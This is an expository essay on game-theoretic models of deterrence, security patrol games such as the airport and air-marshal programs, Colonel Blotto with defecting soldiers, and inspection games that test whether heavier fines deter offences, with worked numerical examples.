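A sunk cost has to be high because an irresolute defender might otherwise imitate it. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) ask in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* what happens if the defender can rule out imitation in advance. Before the defender learns how much it will care about the issue, it commits to a rule for which signal it will send at each level of resolve, and the attacker sees the rule. The defender then learns its resolve and sends the signal that the rule requires. The rule covers only signals, so the defender can still yield if attacked.

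Sawada and colleagues use numbers in one of their charts that illustrate what this saves. A resolute defender values keeping the disputed object at 3 and an irresolute one at 0.8, and both value losing it without a fight at 0. The resolute type values war at 0.3 and the irresolute type at −1.02. Attackers vary in how much they value the object, and a third of them would attack even a defender that was certain to fight.

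If the defender chooses its signal after learning its resolve, an irresolute defender could gain two-thirds of 0.8 by passing as resolute. The signal must therefore reduce the sender's payoff by about 0.53. If the defender commits to a rule before learning its resolve, the two types only need to act differently, so the available signal that reduces the payoff least, say by 0.1, is enough.

The attacker then doesn't care which type sends the costly signal, and the defender saves money by assigning it to the less likely type. If the chance of a resolute defender is below 1/2, resolute defenders pay, as usual. If it is above 1/2, the signal's meaning reverses: irresolute defenders pay, and doing nothing shows resolve. With a 70 per cent chance of being resolute, the defender expects to pay 0.07 under the usual rule and 0.03 under the reversed one. Reich's rival theory of crises also treats costly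 efforts as a sign of irresolution, but its reason is that resolved states won't bother with them.

The next table compares the methods for a defender with a 70 per cent chance of being resolute. Each payoff is an average over the defender's two types, taken before the defender learns its type.

| Method | Defender's expected payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost, chosen after learning its resolve | 1.10 | 23% |
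| Sunk cost, by a rule fixed beforehand | 1.44 | 23% |
| Audience costs of up to 0.6 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Audience cost of 1.02 or more | 1.53 | 33% |

The rule reduces the losses from signalling without changing the chance of war. With or without it, the attacker learns the defender's type, and war happens only when a resolute defender meets an attacker that nothing can deter.

Audience costs still do better than sunk costs if they can be large enough either to make an irresolute defender willing to fight, which takes 1.02 here, or to make bluffing unattractive to it, which would take 1.6. Sawada and colleagues prove that the lower amount is enough to beat sunk costs, even with a rule fixed beforehand. In this case war becomes more likely, because irresolute defenders are now bound to fight as well.

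If the defender can't create audience costs that large, it does better with the rule fixed beforehand, whatever the chance that it is resolute, and war is less likely under that rule. Small audience costs let irresolute defenders bluff, so some attackers test a defender that turns out to be resolute. A slightly larger audience cost can even hurt the defender, because when both types send the strongest signal they have, the attacker learns nothing from it and the irresolute type loses more when it backs down.

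These results depend on attackers valuing the object differently, so that the defender's expected payoff rises at an increasing rate as the attacker becomes more convinced of the defender's resolve. In our earlier example, where every attacker has the same payoffs, the best rule does not fully separate the types. If the defender has a 1/10 chance of being resolute, all its resolute types and 4/9 of its irresolute types could send the same signal. The attacker would then put the chance of resolve at 1/5, which is just enough to deter it if it refrains when indifferent. The defender would be attacked half the time, instead of 90 per cent of the time under full separation.

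The rule's advantage comes entirely from when the defender commits to it. The possible rules are the same as the defender's strategies in the ordinary signalling game, since both specify what signal each type will send. But in the ordinary game the attacker sees only the signal, so an irresolute defender can depart from its strategy without being noticed. Adopting a rule after learning its resolve wouldn't help the defender either. An irresolute defender wouldn't choose a rule that exposed it, so the attacker would draw conclusions from the choice of rule. The types, signals and payoffs are the same in both models, but proving resolve lowers the defender's payoff by 0.53 if it chooses after Nature's move and by 0.1 if it commits before.

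It is doubtful whether governments can make this kind of commitment. Under the reversed rule, an irresolute defender has to lose 0.1 by advertising its weakness, when it could do nothing, pass as resolute and gain 0.53. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could hold it to the rule, and point to the American system of alert levels, which prescribes costly and visible steps in advance. During the Cuban missile crisis, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that the Soviet Union would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert. But alert levels depend on how serious a threat is, which officials can judge from intelligence, while a law about resolve would have to depend on how much the leaders care, which the leaders themselves have the strongest reason to misreport.

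## Should a guard plan for an attacker who is watching?

A government may find it hard to bind itself to a rule about signals, but a police force can commit itself to a patrol plan by following it for months. Anyone who watches long enough can learn how often each place has a guard.

In a *security game*, a defender spreads a limited number of guards over a set of targets, and an attacker picks one target. Each side has two payoffs for every target, one if the attack meets a guard and one if it doesn't. Guarding a target always makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker. The payoffs needn't add up to zero, because both sides may be better off if the attacker switches from a sensitive site to a nearly worthless one.

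If the attacker has watched the patrols, the leader-follower model applies. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker sees it and picks the best target. The attacker still doesn't know where the guards are today because, as *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) explains, it has to plan the attack before the defender draws the day's deployment. But some attackers don't watch, perhaps because watching is costly or the guards are undercover officers. The two sides then choose simultaneously, and Nash equilibrium is the better model. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, asked what a defender should do if it doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces.

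They begin with an ordinary payoff table in which the two models disagree. The defender's payoff comes first:

| Defender | Attacker plays *c* | Attacker plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the attacker does, *a* is better for the defender than *b*. An unobserved defender therefore plays *a*, the attacker plays *c*, and the defender gets 1. If the attacker can see the probabilities the defender uses, the defender does better to play *a* and *b* half the time each. The attacker then expects 0.5 from either *c* or *d*, and by convention breaks the tie in the defender's favour by playing *d*, which gives the defender 2.5 on average. Without that convention, the defender could play *b* 51 per cent of the time, which would make *d* strictly better for the attacker and still give the defender 2.49 on average.

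This table isn't a security game, however, because a switch from *b* to *a* helps both sides if the attacker plays *c*. In a security game, a guard never helps the attacker.

### Why one patrol can suit both cases

In security games, the two models often recommend the same patrol. Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol:

| Terminal | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
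|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | −4 | 0 | 2 |

Korzhyk and colleagues compare a game like this with a zero-sum game in which the attacker's payoffs are the same but the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. When the defender chooses a patrol, what matters is the chance of an attack on each target multiplied by what a guard there would save. One can therefore turn an equilibrium of the real game into an equilibrium of the zero-sum game by keeping the patrol and changing only the attack probabilities:

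new probability for target *i* = λ × old probability × (what a guard at *i* saves the defender) / (what a guard at *i* costs the attacker)

Here λ is a number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the real game, the attacker goes to A with probability 2/3. A guard saves 2 if the attack is at A and 4 if it is at B, so the expected saving is the same at both terminals and the defender is willing to divide its time. In the zero-sum game, the savings are 4 and 2, and the attacker goes to A with probability 1/3. The patrol is at A two-thirds of the time in both games, because the attacker expects the same payoff, 4/3, from either terminal only at that split.

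In a zero-sum game, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly its minimax strategies, the ones that make the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. The attacker's payoffs are the same in both games, so this must also hold in the real game. Oddly, the defender's own losses therefore don't affect how it patrols. The defender loses twice as much at B, yet it guards A twice as often because A is worth twice as much to the attacker.

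The equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker. The two sides therefore can't miscoordinate by aiming for different equilibria, as they can in Chicken, where both may refuse to swerve. The attacker gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, though the defender's payoff may vary.

To bring in the watching attacker, Korzhyk and colleagues need one more condition. If a guard can cover a group of targets on one patrol, it must also be able to cover any part of that group. They then suppose that the defender's best commitment leaves the attacker with more than the minimax payoff, and derive a contradiction:

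- The defender could start from a minimax patrol, which covers the attacker's favourite targets more heavily than the supposed best commitment does.
- It could thin out the cover at those targets until each was worth slightly more to the attacker than the minimax payoff. The condition about parts of a group makes this possible.
- The attacker would still choose among the same favourite targets, since nothing else would be worth as much.
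- Each of those targets would still have more cover than under the supposed best commitment, so the defender would be better off. The supposed best commitment therefore wasn't the best.

So every leader-follower strategy for the defender is a minimax strategy, and also a Nash strategy. A defender that meets the condition can choose its patrol without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

The defender may still do much better when the attacker is watching. In the airport example, a defender who is watched can guard A slightly less than two-thirds of the time. The attacker then strictly prefers A, and the defender loses about 2/3. If the attacker isn't watching, it sometimes goes to B, and the defender loses 4/3 on average.

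The result for unobserved defenders also depends on the attacker playing its part of an equilibrium, which requires it to know the defender's payoffs. A watching attacker needs to know only the patrol. If an unobservant attacker always went to B, the defender in the example would lose 8/3. By guarding A only one-third of the time, the defender could limit its average loss to 4/3 wherever the attacker went. It expects to lose the same amount in equilibrium, so caution seems to do no harm if the attacker isn't watching. If the attacker is watching, the cautious patrol is worse, because the attacker goes to A and the defender loses 4/3 instead of 2/3. Korzhyk and colleagues also give an example in which caution hurts the defender even without a watcher. The attacker always prefers one target, but the cautious defender guards the other, where its possible losses are larger, and gets −1 instead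 of 0.

The result also doesn't cover an attacker that sees today's deployment. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes and one perfect sensor. If an attacker gets through undetected, it gains 3 and the defender loses 1. If it is detected, it loses 1 and the defender gains 1. The attacker may use either route or both. If it can see where the sensor is, it takes the other route and the defender gets −1. If it knows only that each route has the sensor half the time, it tries both and the defender gets 0, as in the simultaneous game. *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) studies attackers that can see where a guard is now and work out where it is likely to go next. Against these attackers, moving unpredictably matters more than keeping the odds secret.

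### Airport checkpoints and air marshals

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR, based on the leader-follower model, to place checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and to assign dog patrols. Each unit covers one target, so the condition about parts of a group holds automatically. Apart from some coincidences in the payoffs, the defender in such a game has only one minimax strategy, which is also its only Nash and leader-follower strategy. The airport police therefore don't need to know which model is right.

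The United States Federal Air Marshals Service has used a similar program, IRIS, to assign armed marshals to flights. Marshals fly tours that bring them back to where they started, so they can't guard the outward flight without also taking the flight home. In principle, a marshal could travel on one leg as an ordinary passenger, but the marshal would have to commit to doing nothing during a hijacking, and the hijackers would have to believe that commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues think this would be difficult in practice.

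A four-target example shows how much this restriction can matter. One guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker never chooses target 3 or 4, because target 1 is always worth more. An unobserved defender therefore keeps its guard at targets 1 and 2. The attacker would then get 3 at target 2 but only 2 at target 1, so it attacks target 2 and the defender gets −2.

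A defender who is being watched wants the attacker to choose target 1. Spending more time at the first pair reduces target 1's appeal much faster than target 2's, so the guard can't be there too often. If the guard is there exactly half the time, the attacker gets 3.5 from either target and attacks target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. The guard spends the other half of its time at two places that nobody will attack.

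If the guard could also cover target 2 alone, the two models would agree again. The defender would always guard target 2 and guard target 1 two-thirds of the time, so the attacker would get 3 from attacking either target. This patrol gives the defender 9⅔ if the attacker has seen it, but still only −2 in the simultaneous game.

### Attackers who strike several targets

The result also fails if the attacker can strike more than one target at once. Suppose the defender has one guard, who can go anywhere, and the attacker can hit two of three targets:

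| Target | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 is disastrous for the defender even if the target is guarded. When the attacker can observe the defender, the defender guards target 1 two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time. This makes all three equally attractive, the attacker chooses targets 2 and 3, and the defender gets −5. When the attacker can't observe the defender, guarding target 1 has no deterrent effect. A guard there reduces the loss from an attack by only 1, compared with 3 at target 2 or 3. The defender therefore leaves target 1 unguarded, the attacker always hits it along with one of the others, and the defender gets −12.5.

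The guard at target 1 works almost entirely by deterring the attacker, so the attacker must know about it. With a single attack, the attacker could balance the defender's incentives by attacking target 1 more often than the others. With two attacks, the attacker would have to attack target 1 with a probability greater than 1, which is impossible.

These examples also show how much the defender loses by planning for the wrong kind of attacker. The next table gives the defender's payoffs, assuming that an attacker who isn't watching plays their part of the simultaneous equilibrium.

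| Game | Defender plans for a watcher and has one | Defender plans for a watcher but has none | Defender plans for no watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions *a* and *b* | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four targets, fixed pairs | 9.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Three targets, two attacks | −5 | −12.8 | −12.5 |

The last column is the same whether or not the attacker is watching. In all three games, planning for an absent watcher lowers the defender's payoff by at most 0.5, while ignoring a real one lowers it by 1.5 to 11.5. This favours planning for a watcher, but the result doesn't hold in every game. If the defender's payoff from *b* against *c* were −100 instead of 0, the even mixture would still give an observed defender 2.5, but it would give an unobserved one −49.5.

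*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) gives a different reason to plan for an attacker who is watching. It says surveillance probably can't reveal the defender's whole mixed strategy, but assumes the attacker knows it anyway, because preparing for a stronger attacker may make the defence more robust. That reasoning is doubtful when payoffs aren't zero-sum. In all three games, the defender gains from being watched even though the attacker knows more, so assuming a watcher is optimistic.

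### How often the models disagree

To test how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. They then checked whether the defender's leader-follower strategy was also a Nash strategy. With one attack and guards that each covered a single target, it always was, as the theorem requires. When guards had to cover fixed groups of two or three targets, there were exceptions in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and these disappeared as the number of available groups grew. This result is encouraging for the air marshals, who mostly fly tours of two flights and have many tours to choose from. With two or three simultaneous attacks, exceptions were much more common across a wide range of settings.

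The payoffs in these games were random whole numbers between −10 and 10, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular airport. They also measure only how often the strategies differ, not how much the defender would lose by choosing the wrong one. The game with four targets shows that this loss can be large even when the strategies rarely differ.

The two kinds of strategy can also be hard to compute. In an ordinary two-player payoff table, leader-follower strategies are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but in security games the reverse can be true. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, show that with several attacks the leader-follower strategy is NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, reports that an algorithm similar to his own finds Nash equilibria quickly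 in such games. A defender facing several attacks may therefore be able to compute the plan for an attacker who isn't watching but not for one who is.

In Conitzer's open problem, the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, so the attacker could be one of several types. He and his colleagues have an algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium in these games that seems fast, but they can't prove that it always is. The equilibria are again interchangeable in generic games of this kind, meaning those without coincidences in the payoffs. Conitzer credits this result to the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra.

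### When the defender can't tell whether it is watched

If the two models give different results and the defender doesn't know which one applies, a game tree can represent the uncertainty. In the tree that Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues propose, Nature first determines, with a stated probability, whether the attacker will see the defender's odds. The defender then chooses its odds without knowing the outcome, and the attacker chooses a target. If the probability of observation is 1, this is the leader-follower game, and if it is 0, it is the simultaneous game. A strategy that is an equilibrium strategy in both games is also one for every probability in between, so defenders that have such a strategy, like the Los Angeles police, don't need the tree.

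The tree is infinite, because the defender can choose any odds at all. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, found a way to solve it by starting with a few possible odds and repeatedly adding the defender's best reply to the attacker's current strategy. One of their examples has a surprising solution:

| Defender | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
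|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| Down | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

An unobserved defender plays up and down with equal probability and gets a payoff of only 0.5. If the attacker is watching, the defender instead plays either up or down with probability 8/9. The attacker responds with far left or far right, and the defender's payoff rises to about 9.1.

Now suppose the attacker sees the odds 99 per cent of the time. If the defender always tilted towards up, an attacker that couldn't see the odds would guess them and play far left. The defender would then do better to tilt towards down, which is just as good against an attacker that sees the odds and better against one that doesn't. So in the only equilibrium, the defender tosses a coin to decide which way to tilt. An attacker that is watching sees the result of the toss before it moves, so the toss isn't equivalent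 to playing the average of the two mixed strategies (even odds), as it normally would be. A payoff table that listed only up and down for the defender would leave out this strategy.

Such cases were rare in the experiments of Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr. They solved games in which each side had 15 actions, and the defender's strategy often matched a Nash strategy and quite often a leader-follower strategy of the original game. In many games from a standard collection, it matched both. In games with purely random payoffs, the defender's strategy depended more on the probability of observation. The method's weak point is that the defender has to estimate this probability, which is hard because a careful watcher leaves little evidence.

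An attacker may also see some of the defender's precautions but not others. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, studies a defender that can commit only to the visible part of its plan. Guards may also change their plans during an attack. Bošanský and Čermák (2015), in *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, point out that most security applications use single-step games, in which nobody can respond to suspicious behaviour. Modelling such a response requires a full game tree, which they solve with von Stengel's sequence form.

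### Attacking troops who may refuse to fight

So far the attacker has been a single player. But in an army, the general chooses the targets and someone else risks capture, and the two may know different things. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) studies this using a Colonel Blotto game, in which two generals divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's choice.

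The model has two battlefields. The attacking general wins a battlefield by sending more troops there than the defender does. The defender gets 1 if the attacker wins neither battlefield, 0 if it wins one and −1 if it wins both, and the attacker gets the negative of that. Each defending soldier can capture one attacking soldier. The attacking soldiers will defect if they think their chance of capture is above a threshold *θ*, and if all of them defect, the defender gets 1.

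Suppose each side has two soldiers, and that each general is equally likely to send both left, send both right or send one each way. On a particular day, the attacker sends one each way and the defender sends both left. What the attacking soldiers expect depends on what they know:

| What the soldiers know | Chance of capture |
|---|---|
| Only the generals' odds | 5/9 for both |
| Today's deployment, but not their own battlefield | 1/2 for both |
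| Today's deployment and their own battlefield | 1 on the left, 0 on the right |

If *θ* is 0.52, both soldiers defect in the first case and both attack in the second. In the third, the left soldier defects and the right soldier attacks.

If soldiers know today's deployment, whether or not they also know their own battlefield, each pair of deployments has a definite payoff. The game can then be written as an ordinary zero-sum payoff table and has an equilibrium. It may not have one if soldiers know only the odds of each deployment. A small change in a general's odds can then push the chance of capture past *θ* and make the whole army defect. The payoff from a mixed strategy is therefore not an average of the payoffs in the table, and the usual proof that every finite game has an equilibrium doesn't apply.

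When each side has two soldiers, the defender can force defection if *θ* is below 1/2 by sending one soldier to each battlefield. If *θ* is at least 2/3, the attacker can use its ordinary Blotto strategy without causing defection. Mott and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists, even in mixed strategies, if *θ* is at least 1/2 but below 2/3.

The generals' best replies form a cycle. When *θ* = 0.6, for example, the attacker can prevent defection by dividing its soldiers at most 20 per cent of the time. It then usually sends both to the same place, so the defender does best to keep its own soldiers together on a randomly chosen side. Against that defender, the attacker should always divide its soldiers. But if it does, the defender can divide its own too, and the attacking soldiers all defect because they expect certain capture. The attacker can hold the defender to 0.4, while the defender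 can guarantee itself only 1/3. These values would be equal if this zero-sum game had an equilibrium, so it has none.

An analyst therefore can't predict a stable pair of strategies in this range. Mott and colleagues suggest that generals who meet repeatedly might settle on cautious strategies or might keep adapting to each other forever. The outcome would depend on how they form their beliefs about the odds.

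The effect of telling attacking soldiers their own battlefield, when they already know the overall deployment, depends on *θ* in this model. If *θ* is below the ratio of defending to attacking troops, the extra information can only hurt the defender, because some soldiers who would have defected learn that their assignment is safe. With three soldiers a side and *θ* at 1/2, for example, the defender wins outright in 10 of the 16 possible deployments if the attacking soldiers don't know their battlefield, but in only 6 if they do. If *θ* is at or above the ratio, the information can only help the defender, because soldiers with dangerous assignments find out and may refuse to go.

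No such simple rule holds for soldiers who know only the odds. With two soldiers a side and *θ* between 1/2 and 2/3, the defender prefers that the soldiers know only the odds rather than the day's deployment. With three a side and the same thresholds, it is the attacker who prefers this.

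## Does a heavier penalty deter offences?

In a simple model of inspection, whether a bigger fine for speeding reduces speeding depends on who moves first and on what the other side can see.

In an *inspection game*, the defender is an inspector and the attacker is someone who might break a rule, such as a driver, a factory that pollutes or a state that has signed an arms control treaty. The inspector has no targets to choose among, as a patrol does, and decides only whether to check. Suppose that an offence gains the offender 1, and that an offender pays a fine of 10 if the inspector checks. Each offence costs the inspector 5. A check costs it 1 and recovers 4 if there has been an offence. The fine goes to the treasury, not to the inspector. With the inspector's payoff first:

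| Inspector | Offender offends | Offender complies |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | −2, −9 | −1, 0 |
| Does not check | −5, 1 | 0, 0 |

### When neither side sees the other's choice

If the two sides choose simultaneously, there is no pure equilibrium. Nobody would offend if the inspector always checked, but an inspector who expected no offences would stop checking, and then offending would be worthwhile again.

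In the mixed equilibrium, each side makes the other indifferent between its two options. If the inspector checks with probability *q*, an offence is worth 1 − 10*q* to the offender, which is zero when *q* is 1/10. If the offender offends with probability *p*, a check costs 1 and recovers 4*p* on average, so the inspector is indifferent when *p* is 1/4. At these probabilities, the inspector loses 1.25 on average and the offender gets 0.

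If the fine doubles to 20, an offence is worth 1 − 20*q*, so the inspector checks with probability 1/20, half as often as before. The offender still offends a quarter of the time, because the inspector's payoffs don't depend on the fine.

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis showed that in any simultaneous game with preferences like these, a heavier penalty leaves the frequency of offences unchanged and reduces the frequency of enforcement. He put the conclusion in the title of a follow-up, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). Rewards for good behaviour fail for the same reason. If the government paid 0.5 to everyone who complied, the inspector would check with probability 1/20 and offending would stay at 1/4.

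Tsebelis accused economists who study crime of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", treating a rational opponent as part of nature. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, because rain doesn't respond to their plans. If the chance of a police check were also fixed at 1/10, doubling the fine would make an offence worth −1 and drivers would stop speeding. But police who notice that drivers have slowed down will check less, and some drivers will then speed again.

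The heavier fine doesn't help the inspector either. It halves the number of checks, but this saves nothing on average because each check costs 1 and recovers 4 a quarter of the time. The inspector still loses 1.25. Tsebelis suggests that the top of a hierarchy will raise penalties to reduce monitoring, but that makes sense only if monitoring has costs that aren't included in the inspector's payoffs.

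In this version, offending falls only if the inspector's payoffs change. If a successful check recovered 8 instead of 4, offending would fall to 1/8. A fine can therefore reduce offending if the inspector keeps it. With a fine of 10 on top of the 4 already recovered, the inspector is indifferent between checking and not checking when offending is at 1/14, and doubling the fine lowers that to 1/24.

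### An inspector who commits to a visible rate

Suppose instead that the inspector can commit to a rate of checks that the offender sees before choosing. If the rate is above 1/10, the offender expects to lose by offending, so offending stops. The inspector's loss falls from 1.25 to about 0.1, all of it from the checks. If the rate is below 1/10, the offender offends every time and the inspector loses at least 4.7.

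A committed inspector checks at almost the same rate as in the simultaneous game, yet offending falls from 25 per cent to zero. Some offending has to occur in the simultaneous game because the inspector would otherwise have no reason to check, whereas a committed inspector checks anyway. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same pattern when an inspector must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods. The inspector commits to the same randomised schedule it would use in the simultaneous game, but the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain.

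A heavier fine lowers the cost of deterrence here. With a fine of 20, an inspection rate just above 1/20 deters offences, which costs the inspector about 0.05 instead of the 0.1 needed with a fine of 10. A heavier fine can also reduce offending when the inspector's budget is too small to deter it at the lower fine. If the inspector can afford to check only one time in 15, a fine of 10 deters nobody, while a fine of 20 deters everybody.

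Tsebelis thought his result survived this change in the order of moves. He argued that if the police set a rate above equilibrium, the public would stop offending and the police would then want to reduce the rate. This holds if the police can revise their decision, but a leader in a leader-follower game can't. His argument doesn't show that commitment would make no difference, but it does show why commitment is difficult, since an inspector that has stopped all offending could save its last 0.1 by not inspecting.

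Much of the work on inspection games has the two sides choose simultaneously, but specialists in arms control verification and similar problems have also studied inspectors who commit to a strategy first. In their survey chapter *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) include the case of an inspector who becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and binding itself to it. They think this suits inspection particularly well, because an inspector can credibly publish its procedures and follow them, while someone who plans to break the rules can hardly announce that. *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter on verification, adds that in practice the inspected side complies in the vast majority of cases. This fits the commitment model better than a simultaneous game in which a quarter of the players offend, but it is weak evidence, because the simultaneous game also predicts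 few offences if checks cost little compared with what they recover.

Real inspections sometimes report an offence where there was none. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study announced procedures that can produce false alarms, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the inspected side still complies. Suppose that one in ten of the compliant people who are checked is wrongly fined 10. Complying then costs *q* on average, so the inspector must check with a probability above 1/9 instead of 1/10, and people who comply lose about 0.11 each. Doubling the fine halves the necessary rate but leaves that average loss unchanged, because half as many innocent people pay twice as much each.

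In an experiment in *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2025), participants playing police officers chose between patrolling and investigating, and those playing civilians chose between producing and stealing. Stronger reprimands for false punishments did not weaken deterrence, since the amount of crime did not change, and they raised civilians' incomes.

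Commitment can also reverse the effect of the inspector's own incentives. In the simultaneous game, a larger bonus for catching offenders reduces offending. Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, finds that when the inspector leads, stronger incentives to enforce the law increase the number of offences. For example, an inspector might receive a bonus of 4 for each offender it catches and not care about the harm. If it checks slightly less than one time in ten, everyone offends and it earns about 0.3 on average. If it checks slightly more than one time in ten, everyone complies and it loses about 0.1, so it does better when people offend.

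### An inspector who sees signs of an offence

In the third version, the offender moves first and the inspector learns something about that move before deciding whether to check. If the inspector can see clearly whether there has been an offence, the game can be solved by backward induction. After an offence, the inspector loses 2 in total if it checks and 5 if it doesn't, so it checks. The offender expects this and complies, and the inspector loses nothing. Any fine above 1 has this effect, so doubling a fine of 10 doesn't change the outcome.

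Tsebelis's equations don't describe this version, although he applied them to one like it. In his example of economic sanctions, a country decides whether to violate some rule, and another country then decides whether to punish it. His model assumes that the second country would rather punish a violation than ignore it. If the second country can see the violation, its threat is credible, and the first country will comply when it would lose more from the sanctions than it would gain from the violation. The mixed equilibrium returns only if the second country can't tell whether the first has violated the rule.

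Usually the inspector sees something in between, such as an odd tax return or a truck parked at the wrong site. Suppose a suspicious sign appears after 80 per cent of offences and 10 per cent of the time when there has been no offence. If nobody ever offended, every sign would be false and the inspector would ignore it, so there must be some offending. The inspector is indifferent about following up a sign when the chance that it reflects an offence is 1/4. By Bayes' rule, this happens when the offender offends 4 per cent of the time. The inspector follows up one sign in eight, which makes the offender indifferent about offending, and loses 0.2 on average.

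Doubling the fine now makes the inspector follow up only one sign in 16, and offending stays at 4 per cent, as Tsebelis described. But this result depends on the false signs. Suppose that signs never appear by mistake but follow only 8 per cent of offences. With a fine of 10, signs are too rare to deter by themselves, and the offender offends about 27 per cent of the time. With a fine of 20, an offence is worth 1 − 0.08 × 20 = −0.6 to the offender even if the inspector checks only after a sign, so offending stops.

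| What each side sees | Offending with a fine of 10 | Inspector's loss | Effect of a fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | 25% | 1.25 | Half as many checks, same offending |
| Offender sees a binding rate of checks | None | About 0.1 | Deterrence costs half as much |
| Inspector sees any offence clearly | None | 0 | None |
| Inspector sees signs, some of them false | 4% | 0.2 | Half as many checks, same offending |

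If an inspectorate publishes its inspection rates, a ministry that used the simultaneous model would wrongly conclude that a heavier fine could not save money. If inspectors instead decide each morning where to go, a ministry that used the commitment model would expect a heavier fine to help, but would find that the inspectors just carried out fewer inspections.

### The replies to Tsebelis

The first replies appeared the year after Tsebelis's article, in Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis's exchange *Crime and Punishment* (1990). William Bianco objected that a single-round model is wrong because police and public meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook objected that two players are too few. Repetition could matter a good deal, because police who meet the same drivers every week may keep checking more often than is worthwhile on any one day to protect a reputation for doing so, as the chain store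 does when it fights early rivals. The police would then be nearly committed to checking.

In a further article, *Crime and Punishment*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) thought that these commentaries had not refuted Tsebelis's main criticism, that policy analysts use the wrong theory when they treat the police as a fixed probability. They then turned to the argument about payoffs, which is separate because one can accept that inspectors respond to offenders without accepting that penalties never matter.

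Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the argument about payoffs fails when the policy-maker moves first. They found that even in a simultaneous game, it holds only if the changes in payoffs are small enough and players choose among separate options rather than along a continuous scale.

Tsebelis's result applies only once the fine exceeds the gain from the offence. In the original game, with a fine of 0.5, offending is worthwhile even for someone certain to be caught, so everyone offends. Raising the fine to 10 reduces the share who offend to a quarter. Above the gain from the offence, however, a fine of two million deters no better than a fine of 2.

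A heavier fine can reduce offending when the offender chooses how much to offend on a continuous scale. Suppose the offender chooses an amount *x* between 0 and 1, such as how much waste to dump. It gains *x* − *x*²/2 and pays a fine of *Fx* if the inspector checks. The inspector chooses a probability *q* of checking, which costs it *q*²/2. The inspector loses *x* from the offence but recovers half of that if it checks. The offender's best reply is *x* = 1 − *qF*, as long as that isn't negative, and the inspector's is *q* = *x*/2. In the simultaneous game, raising *F* from 1 to 2 reduces offending from 0.67 to 0.50 and the chance of a check from 0.33 to 0.25. The fine affects both because neither side has to randomise to keep the other indifferent.

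Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, analyse a more general model of this kind and compare all three orders. They reject the view that only an inspector can lead. An offender doesn't have to announce anything, because an oil spill is visible and can't be undone. They find that a heavier sanction reduces offending whichever side moves first. The simple example behaves the same way:

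| Order of moves | Offending and checks, fine of 1 | Offending and checks, fine of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.50 and 0.25 |
| Inspector commits first | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Offender moves first and the inspector sees the amount | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.33 and 0.17 |

Leshem and Tabbach also show that committing isn't always best for the inspector. If the fine is low, the offender hardly responds to the rate of checks, so a committed inspector spends a lot and deters little. With a fine of 0.2 in the example, the inspector loses about 0.80 if it commits and 0.75 if it waits to see the amount of offending. Offending is also higher when it commits, at 0.88 instead of 0.83. This happens because the inspector can commit only to one rate for all offences. If it could commit to a rate for each possible amount, it could choose the same rates it would have chosen after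 waiting, and so do at least as well.

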